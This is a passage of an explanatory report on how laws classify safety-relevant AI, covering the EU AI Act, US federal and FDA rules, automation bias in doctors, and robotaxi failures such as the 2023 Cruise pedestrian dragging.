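"Safety component" has a narrower meaning for infrastructure than for products. Under the European Commission's draft, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. It can do so by detecting danger or a need for maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise do not count, and neither do systems used solely for cybersecurity. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.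 The draft lists no separate failure test for infrastructure, although the gas optimiser qualifies as a safety component under that test.

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line, and repeats them on a web page for companies, European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analysis that advises on traffic flow but triggers no changes |
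| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts of electricity demand |
| Digital infrastructure | Control of fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predictions of network load |

The two traffic systems show the difference most clearly. An error by an AI that controls the lights could send two streams of cars into the same junction. When the AI only offers advice, nothing changes on the road until somebody acts on it, and the lights work without the system. The law does not treat the demand forecast as a safety matter because, according to the European Commission, other systems handle the grid's core safety functions.

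### Examples that are hard to reconcile

Other examples are harder to reconcile. A system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, even though the European Commission says the bridge can be managed without it and compares it to an emergency button. A system that predicts when roads need maintenance is not high-risk, partly because the roads can function without it. Since both systems are dispensable, a better explanation for the difference is that a bridge could collapse if its detector missed a heavy load, whereas the maintenance system is one of several precautions.

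Anomaly detection on a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but a system that detects anomalies and warns the control room of a coming outage is not high-risk. The European Commission reasons that the warning is only one precaution among several, that operators decide what to do about it, and that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. The last point is true of false alarms but does not cover missed anomalies. Operators who have come to rely on the warnings could leave a line overloaded because none came. The Commission itself lists missed detections among the failures of products, and it is difficult to see why they should matter less on a grid.

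The hypothetical waterworks, where an AI model sets the chlorine dose, is also a difficult case. Too little chlorine could make thousands of people ill without damaging any pipes, so on a literal reading the model does nothing to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. But the European Commission treats a system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, which suggests that it would include the chlorine model too. However, the limiter is a backup that could prevent the harm, which counts against high-risk status. Taking the limiter into account makes sense, provided somebody verifies that it is independent. The limiter is not an AI system, so the Act does not apply to it.

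### Can an excluded forecast cause harm?

The European Commission describes an AI system that predicts imbalances between electricity supply and demand, for instance for every 15 minutes, under a person's supervision. Grid planners and companies that trade electricity use the forecasts. The Commission accepts that an error could mislead both groups, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the supply. It still does not treat the system as a safety matter, because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

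The link between a forecast and physical harm is indirect but not necessarily weak. If many companies adjust their plans to the same wrong forecast, their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Grid operators keep reserves to cover such errors, so most bad forecasts probably cost only money, but one is more dangerous on a day when reserves are already low. The draft's test of directness sorts systems by the number of steps between output and harm, but engineers need to know whether anything along the way would stop the error.

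Under the draft, an optimiser in one household's boiler can be a safety component because of what happens when it fails, while a forecast that helps balance a national grid is not. This may be reasonable if the grid has good safeguards and the boiler has none. But the draft excludes the forecast because its role is indirect, without requiring anyone to show that the safeguards would work.

A court could also reject the narrow test. The Act's single definition of a safety component includes the failure test. In July 2026, after the draft came out, the European Union added a paragraph confirming that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety, and that paragraph is not limited to products. In the Commission's favour, the Act's own examples for infrastructure, a water-pressure monitor and a fire alarm controller, are both protective devices. A court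 could accept that a bad forecast does not by itself "endanger" anyone, but the wording does not require that reading.

### Same software, different deployer

The condition about critical entities comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which national governments identify the organisations that provide essential services. The AI Act uses that directive's definition of critical infrastructure. The European Commission concludes that a system can be high-risk on this route only if a designated organisation uses it. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same system falls outside the scope if its deployer has not been designated.

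The condition makes some sense, because organisations that provide essential services tend to serve many people, and an error is more dangerous when more people are exposed to it. But a designation describes the organisation, not how the AI system works or what protects people from its errors. The Walkerton outbreak began at a town well, and a government could easily leave a supplier of that size off its list. Fewer legal requirements would then apply to the same dosing software in the town than in the city, even if the town had no limiter.

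It also creates a practical problem for suppliers, because a deployer does not have to disclose that it is a critical entity. The European Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without giving the reason. Contract demands should work for a large utility with a careful purchasing department. But a supplier that sells mostly to small utilities has less reason to pay for compliance, because few of its customers will ask for it.

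### The case for a narrow scope

The European Commission argues that a short, closed list keeps the rules targeted and proportionate, and spares most AI systems in the listed areas from unnecessary burdens. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that meet conditions in the Act. A system outside the infrastructure category may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The category excludes the nuclear parts of power stations, which nuclear law covers.

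A good argument for this approach is that almost everything on a power grid depends on forecasts, and all forecasts are sometimes wrong. If the law treated every forecast as high-risk, companies and regulators would spend much of their time on errors that operators already expect and correct. Heavy duties might also discourage a utility from adding an AI warning system that could make an already safe plant safer.

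The argument is strongest where a system has independent safeguards that somebody has tested. It gives little support to the deployer condition, which can exempt a system with no independent safeguards. A rule that also depended on what would stop a dangerous error would be more complicated, but it would match the danger better.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does one of four things:

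- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

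These exceptions do not apply to products on the Annex I route, or to any system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate them. The provider assesses whether an exception applies, and must document that assessment and register the system. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate risk assessment, even though some risks may remain. But the Commission wants the exceptions read strictly, because they depart from rules meant to protect fundamental rights, among other things. A provider cannot qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because modules that together shape a decision count as one system. Adding a person to approve the output is also not enough to qualify.

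The exceptions were mainly designed for decisions about people, such as school admissions or welfare claims. McCann FitzGerald expect them to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a power grid does far more than administrative work. For infrastructure, the main question is whether the system is a safety component.

### What changed in July 2026

The amendment kept both tests for a safety component and made the purpose test more explicit. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Union said the old definition was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

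New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft guidelines quote the old definition, but the amendment should not change the results for the gas optimiser, the heating scheduler, the lift doors or lane assistance. The main definition also covers danger to property, but the exception for dangerous failures mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether an optimiser that could wreck an expensive machine without hurting anyone is excluded.

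High-risk status has limited direct effect in transport. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Vehicles, aviation and rail are in Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply and the main requirements are meant to come later through each sector's own laws. A lane assistance system can therefore be high-risk without the Act's main duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, applying to it directly. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI requirements "into account" when it writes certain new rules, which leaves it some discretion over the result.

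The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so machinery law will now govern the camera system that protects workers from a robot. The Commission has to add matching AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission can limit specific duties under the AI Act where the product's own law gives equal or better protection.

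Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment because they refer to different steps. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), by the law firm Garrigues, gives 29 June, when the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved the amendment. The regulation's official title gives 8 July, when it was signed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
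| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves the text |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of both institutions sign it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for products under Annex I |

The duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. As of December 2026, a provider can work out that its system will be high-risk, but the main duties do not yet apply.

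Many systems will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to the type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether other systems have to comply will depend on what counts as a significant change. A supplier might describe a new version of a model as routine maintenance, even though it can introduce new errors without changing the model's purpose or structure.

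The guidelines may settle some of these questions. Public consultation on the draft ended on 23 June 2026, and in September the European Commission still described the guidelines as a draft on its page for companies. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

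## Is an output less dangerous when a person must act on it?

A person who has to approve an output before anything happens is a safeguard, like the limiter at the waterworks. Two US rules, one for AI that federal agencies use and one for software that advises clinicians, set lighter requirements if people reach their own conclusions and stricter ones if they mainly rely on the software. Recent experiments with doctors give reasons to doubt that people do reach their own conclusions.

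### The "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage technology. Its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include human health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, civil rights, and access to jobs or government services. The word "a" means that an output can be one principal basis among several. OMB sets no numerical threshold for how heavily a decision or action must rely on the output.

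OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot escape the rules just by having someone click "approve". The newest official reading of the "principal basis" test concerns hiring, but its reasoning also applies to safety. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, tells agencies to identify what actually justifies a decision. An AI summary of an applicant's documents is generally not a principal basis if an official studies the documents and would reach the same result from them alone, but it is one if officials in practice approve the summary without checking them.

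Suppose a federal agency uses AI to find cracks in photographs of a dam. An engineer who examines every photograph and writes an independent report is not relying mainly on the AI. An engineer who examines only the photographs the AI has flagged, however carefully, is relying on the AI alone to rule out the others. OMB recognises that AI can create risks even when nobody notices that a decision took place, as when it "silently declines to take an action".

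Kupor's test depends on records, which are imperfect evidence of what a reviewer did, because an official can accept an AI's conclusion and then find documents to support it. Kupor partly addresses this by treating an output as a principal basis if the official's written reasons merely restate the AI's. A better check would be to give officials some cases where the AI is known to be wrong and count how many they correct.

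### What federal agencies must do

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. Several involve physical danger:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, fire systems, food safety and traffic control
- movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
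- the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
- the design, construction or testing of equipment and public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed
- medical functions of devices, and the diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment of patients

An agency can decide that a use on the list does not meet the definition, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For uses that remain high-impact, agencies must test the system before deploying it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also let affected people appeal where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

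OMB gave agencies a year from 3 April 2025 to document these practices. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the full requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and normally publish a summary. In its compliance plan, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents says it does not expect to issue any waivers (NTSB, 2025). It also plans to consider whether AI could influence its findings about accidents or its safety recommendations, which may affect people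 far from the original crash.

The memo binds only federal agencies. It applies to a sepsis alarm in a federal veterans' hospital but not to the same alarm in a private hospital. It also doesn't govern the rules that agencies write for private companies, and it excludes AI in national security systems.

### From two categories to one

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024), which had separate categories for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Under that memo, agencies already had to consider whether an output was a principal basis for a decision or action. M-25-21 keeps that test but changes some of the accompanying controls.

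| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Who can exempt a use on the presumed list | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Telling OMB about the exemption | Within 30 days | On request |
| Operator training | Must address problems such as automation bias | Must cover how to interpret and act on outputs and manage risks |
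| Weighing benefits against risks | Agencies should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Agencies document expected benefits and potential impacts, and an official accepts the risk |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much survived, including the chief AI officers and the public inventories of AI uses. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the new approach as a way to avoid extra layers of approval. A single category is simpler, particularly for systems that affect both rights and safety, such as a tool that allocates medical care. But it makes some requirements less specific to physical danger. For example, an appeal can restore a wrongly refused benefit but can't undo a collision.

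The rules on fail-safes also became looser. Young required a fail-safe whenever a person could not practicably step in immediately to stop or change a decision or action that might significantly affect rights or safety. OMB now requires one "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency with poor existing practices could use that wording to justify not having a fail-safe.

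### When advice to clinicians is not a medical device

The second rule applies to software makers, whether their customers are public or private. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside that definition does not need clearance or approval as a device from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet to be excluded:

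1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
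4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. Software that advises patients directly does not meet the third criterion.

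The fourth criterion resembles the "principal basis" test, but it depends on what the maker intends and what the software shows. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses, how they developed and validated it, and how well it worked in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data in the individual case. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is still a device because the clinician cannot see which information the algorithm used or which variables mattered most.

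These disclosures make independent review possible, but they do not show that it happens. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to establish whether they meet the criterion. A test that measures only whether clinicians understand the explanation could miss the main problem, which is that they may understand it fully and still accept a wrong recommendation.

### A list with one item

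Under the third criterion, software must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. In the 2022 edition of the guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under the 2026 edition, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

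For example, software may suggest one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the leeway does not apply. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, suggests thinking of the acceptable output as a list that happens to have one item. A program that hides other reasonable options would still fail the criterion.

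The leeway is an enforcement policy and does not change the law. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute and left "clinically appropriate" undefined. The missing definition is awkward because the software may be wrong about whether only one option is appropriate. If it wrongly rules out every diagnosis but one, its output looks the same as when only one diagnosis is justified. A clinician then has to think of the missing alternatives unprompted, which is harder than comparing several on a screen.

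### Heart risk in ten years or tonight

The 2022 guidance excluded support for urgent decisions under the third criterion. Hardian Health explain that the FDA moved this exclusion to the fourth criterion in the 2026 edition. Because the wording had been dropped from the third, some readers concluded that urgent software was no longer automatically a device. A version issued on 6 January 2026 still contained some of the old wording, which the FDA removed on 29 January. Under the current text, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. The leeway for single recommendations does not help such software, which must still meet the other criteria.

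*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, points out that the FDA's discussion of automation bias is now under the fourth criterion too. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It says that urgency makes automation bias worse, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decisions.

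The urgency of a prediction can affect whether the FDA enforces its device requirements. The agency does not intend to enforce them for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that indicates strain on the heart. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA continues to oversee it as a device.

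The difference comes from how much time there is to catch an error, not from severity, since a heart attack can kill whether it happens tonight or in ten years. The ten-year forecast leaves time to question the inputs, repeat the blood test and see the patient again. If the 24-hour forecast is wrongly reassuring, the patient may die before anyone reviews it. Alarms for stroke and sepsis still count as medical devices for similar reasons.

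The FDA does not say how many days make a prediction non-urgent. The leeway can apply to estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, whereas software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements is time-critical. Developers have to judge the cases in between. The urgency of the disease is only a rough guide to the time available for review. A clinician may have weeks to decide about a patient's cholesterol, but only two minutes to read the software's explanation before the next appointment.

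The FDA may soon combine reliance and severity more explicitly for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use the technology. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a framework with two axes: how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the approach but wants refinements. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

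### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* gives the main details. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and gave them six fictitious cases with optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received sound advice, and the other received advice to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice.

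The errors affected three of the six cases, according to Patel, who writes the newsletter AI-Rx. The group given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group averaged 84.9%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. Patel also reports a reduction of 14 points, which may be a statistically adjusted figure. The group given flawed advice was also 18.3 points less accurate on the most likely diagnosis. If the averages cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

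These doctors had training, were free to ignore the advice and faced no patient in immediate danger, yet they did not reliably filter out the errors. The trial does not show that flawed AI advice made them worse than they would have been alone, because the comparison group had good AI advice. That advice may have helped the comparison group, which would explain part of the gap. Doctors may also take less care with fictitious cases than with real patients. But real clinics have pressures that a trial may lack. The researchers' list of conditions that can worsen automation bias, reproduced in the trials database MedPath, includes time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives to work quickly.

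*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. The control group saw the recommendations alone, much as in the earlier trial. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers based the ratings on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher.

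This suggests that reviewers do better with guidance on where to look. The three rating models served as extra readers, and because the researchers had planted the errors, nothing made those models especially likely to share them. A naturally occurring error might come from a gap in the medical literature that all four models had learned from. A wrong diagnosis could then be marked green, and doctors who had learned to trust the colours might check it less than they would have without them.

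### When the AI is switched off

Reviewers also need to keep the skill that makes their judgement useful. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied whether doctors who had become used to this help performed differently without it.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports on a study at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, involving 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection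 Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The fall is large for such a short period. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that it was a surprise and suggested over-reliance on AI as a partial cause. But the study compared two periods without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter, such as a different mix of patients or heavier workloads, could have contributed. Detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper. This makes a fluke at one centre less likely, but doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

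If the effect is real, it weakens the usual backup plan for an AI failure, which is to let people take over. It might also weaken review while the AI is running. A doctor who has stopped searching the parts of the screen the AI hasn't marked is unlikely to find what it missed. The study did not test this directly.

### Better than a person alone

None of this means that people should work without AI. Numerous trials have found higher adenoma detection with AI, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. In one, the British COLO-DETECT trial, an AI module increased the average number of adenomas that doctors found per procedure (The Hospitalist, 2025). Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves said their results were no reason to avoid AI.

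The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose AI raises the detection rate 2 percentage points above its old level when it is on, and lost skill lowers the rate 6 points below that level when it is off. Patients benefit overall only if the AI is on for more than three-quarters of examinations. If the gain is 6 points, it has to be on for more than half. A hospital that uses AI for nearly every patient could have a much better detection rate overall, provided it has a plan for the days when the system fails.

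A team's good results do not show that its reviewer catches errors, however. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the chance that the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The team's error rate is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

Suppose that doctors alone are wrong in 10% of cases and the AI alone in 5%, and that a doctor reviewing the AI's answers corrects a fifth of its errors but changes 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The team is then wrong in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5% of cases. Researchers comparing the team with doctors alone would be right to call the system a success, since it halves the error rate, but the AI would have done about as well without the review.

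If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the doctor's habits stay the same, the team is wrong in about 1.8% of cases, so review adds more errors than it removes. More errors do not always mean more danger, because some errors do less harm than others. For example, a signaller at a level crossing might be allowed to turn a green signal red but not a red one green. Mistaken interventions would then mostly delay trains, while each correct one might prevent a collision.

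### What a reviewer needs

Human review is most likely to work if the reviewer has enough time, independent information, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse, and has seen enough errors to stay attentive. The two US rules cover these conditions unevenly.

| Condition | FDA's fourth criterion | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Excludes urgent decisions | Requires a fail-safe where practicable |
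| Independent information | Calls for disclosure of inputs, methods and study results | Leaves the details to agencies |
| Skill | Expects users with suitable training | Requires periodic training |
| Authority to refuse | Assumes that the clinician makes the final decision | Requires suitable human oversight and intervention |
| Experience of errors | Sets no requirement | Sets no specific requirement |

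A person needs enough time to notice a problem, check it and act. If a machine acts within one second, a person can only watch, so an automatic safeguard has to provide the protection. The time allowed should also be realistic for a busy day. If a clinician has 60 recommendations to review and each explanation takes five minutes to check, proper review would take five hours.

Information is independent if it can reveal the AI's error. A doctor who reads only an AI's summary of a patient's notes cannot see what the summary left out. Explanations written by the AI have the same weakness, since a fluent account of a wrong diagnosis may make the diagnosis more convincing. One remedy is for reviewers to record their own conclusions before they see the output. This takes longer and gives up some of the savings expected from AI, so it makes most sense where an error could be fatal.

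Skill requires practice on cases without AI. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies that way and track detection rates, but those patients might lose the benefit of the AI. Practicing on simulators or recorded examinations would avoid that loss, but may not exercise all the same skills. Pilots and grid control room operators have a similar problem getting practice when automation handles most of the routine work.

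A person's authority to reject AI outputs depends on what happens after they reject one. A nurse who must write a report and call a supervisor after each override will probably override recommendations less often than one who only has to click. Managers can also weaken this authority by setting targets for speed or for agreement with the AI. Still, the doctors in Pakistan could reject any suggestion, so authority alone is not enough.

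The last condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer checks 20 a day, an error will appear about once in 50 working days. It is unclear how frequent errors must be to keep reviewers attentive, and this probably varies with the task. Because real threats are rare, airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check, then tell them whether they caught each one. A hospital or railway could similarly plant errors, as long as the system removes them before anyone can act on them. This would also help the organisation estimate how many errors its reviewers catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

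## How do wrong outputs cause danger in transport?

In a driverless car, nobody reviews an output before the car acts on it. Many times a second, the software produces a chain of outputs, each based on the one before. An error early in the chain can become a hazard before anyone could notice it.

### From sensors to steering

A typical robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, has cameras, radar and lidar. Its software detects objects in the sensor data and classifies them, for example as a cyclist or a parked van. It tracks each object to estimate its speed and direction, and it locates the car on a detailed map. It then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed that avoid those predicted positions, and a controller turns the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

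Later stages largely use earlier outputs as if they were correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner plans for an empty road. If the classifier labels a crouching child as a bush, the software predicts no movement. When tracking fails, the software loses the person's speed and direction, so it has little basis for predicting their path even if the detector finds them again a moment later. If the software has the car's position wrong, it may choose a manoeuvre suited to a lane the car is not in. The planner can also fail with perfect information, by leaving too little room for surprises.

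A correct output can also come too late to help, so some systems have a cruder check that brakes for anything in the road ahead without waiting for the classifier to identify it.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The empty robotaxi set off from a green light beside a Nissan with a human driver, and the pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal.

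| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
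| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for the last time |

A machine-learning model's first prediction, that the woman would be out of the lane before the robotaxi arrived, was correct. But the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in its lane, which left less time to respond to what happened next. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

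The robotaxi was doing 18.4 mph when she came back into the lane. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 0.8 g, needs about 14 feet to stop from that speed. That left 7 feet, or roughly a quarter of a second, for the software to react, but it took about half a second. At 13.5 mph and the same distance, the software would have had about 0.7 seconds, which would have been enough.

The crude check for whether the road was occupied triggered the braking. By then the software was only intermittently classifying the woman as a pedestrian, even though the Nissan had hit her a few feet away, in view of the robotaxi's cameras.

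### Why pulling over was the wrong response

After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, it moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which wrote the technical report, identified three errors that contributed to the software's decision to move, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The part of the car nearest to her blocked the lidar's view, and the collision detector registered a side impact.

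A car stopped in a traffic lane after a minor side impact is a hazard, so the software directed the car to pull over. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The name is misleading because, as Koopman points out, nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal. In this case, the safest action was to stay still because a person was under the car.

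The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, but her body resisted the movement and a wheel began to spin. The software registered a motion fault and stopped the car. It still had not detected a person, although a side camera had shown her feet and lower legs throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

The remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened, but there is no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November.

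Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The system worked as its engineers had built it to, but they had not prepared it for this situation. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". The investigation deserves some caution because the clients of the law firm behind the main report include both Cruise and General Motors, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) notes. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Yet even according to the technical report, an alert human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

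*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that after hitting a pedestrian, a robotaxi should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. Koopman suspects that Cruise had avoided such waits because the public was angry about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. Two years after the mishap, a power cut in San Francisco showed that waiting can cause problems when many cars do it at once.

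### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 electricity customers in San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). The power cut had knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025).

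Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It sometimes also sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that these requests spiked. This created a backlog, which delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

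For example, suppose five remote workers can each answer 60 requests an hour, and the fleet normally sends 100 an hour. Together, the workers can answer 300 an hour, three times the usual load. If a power cut raises the rate to 600 an hour, requests arrive twice as fast as the workers can answer them. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait half an hour.

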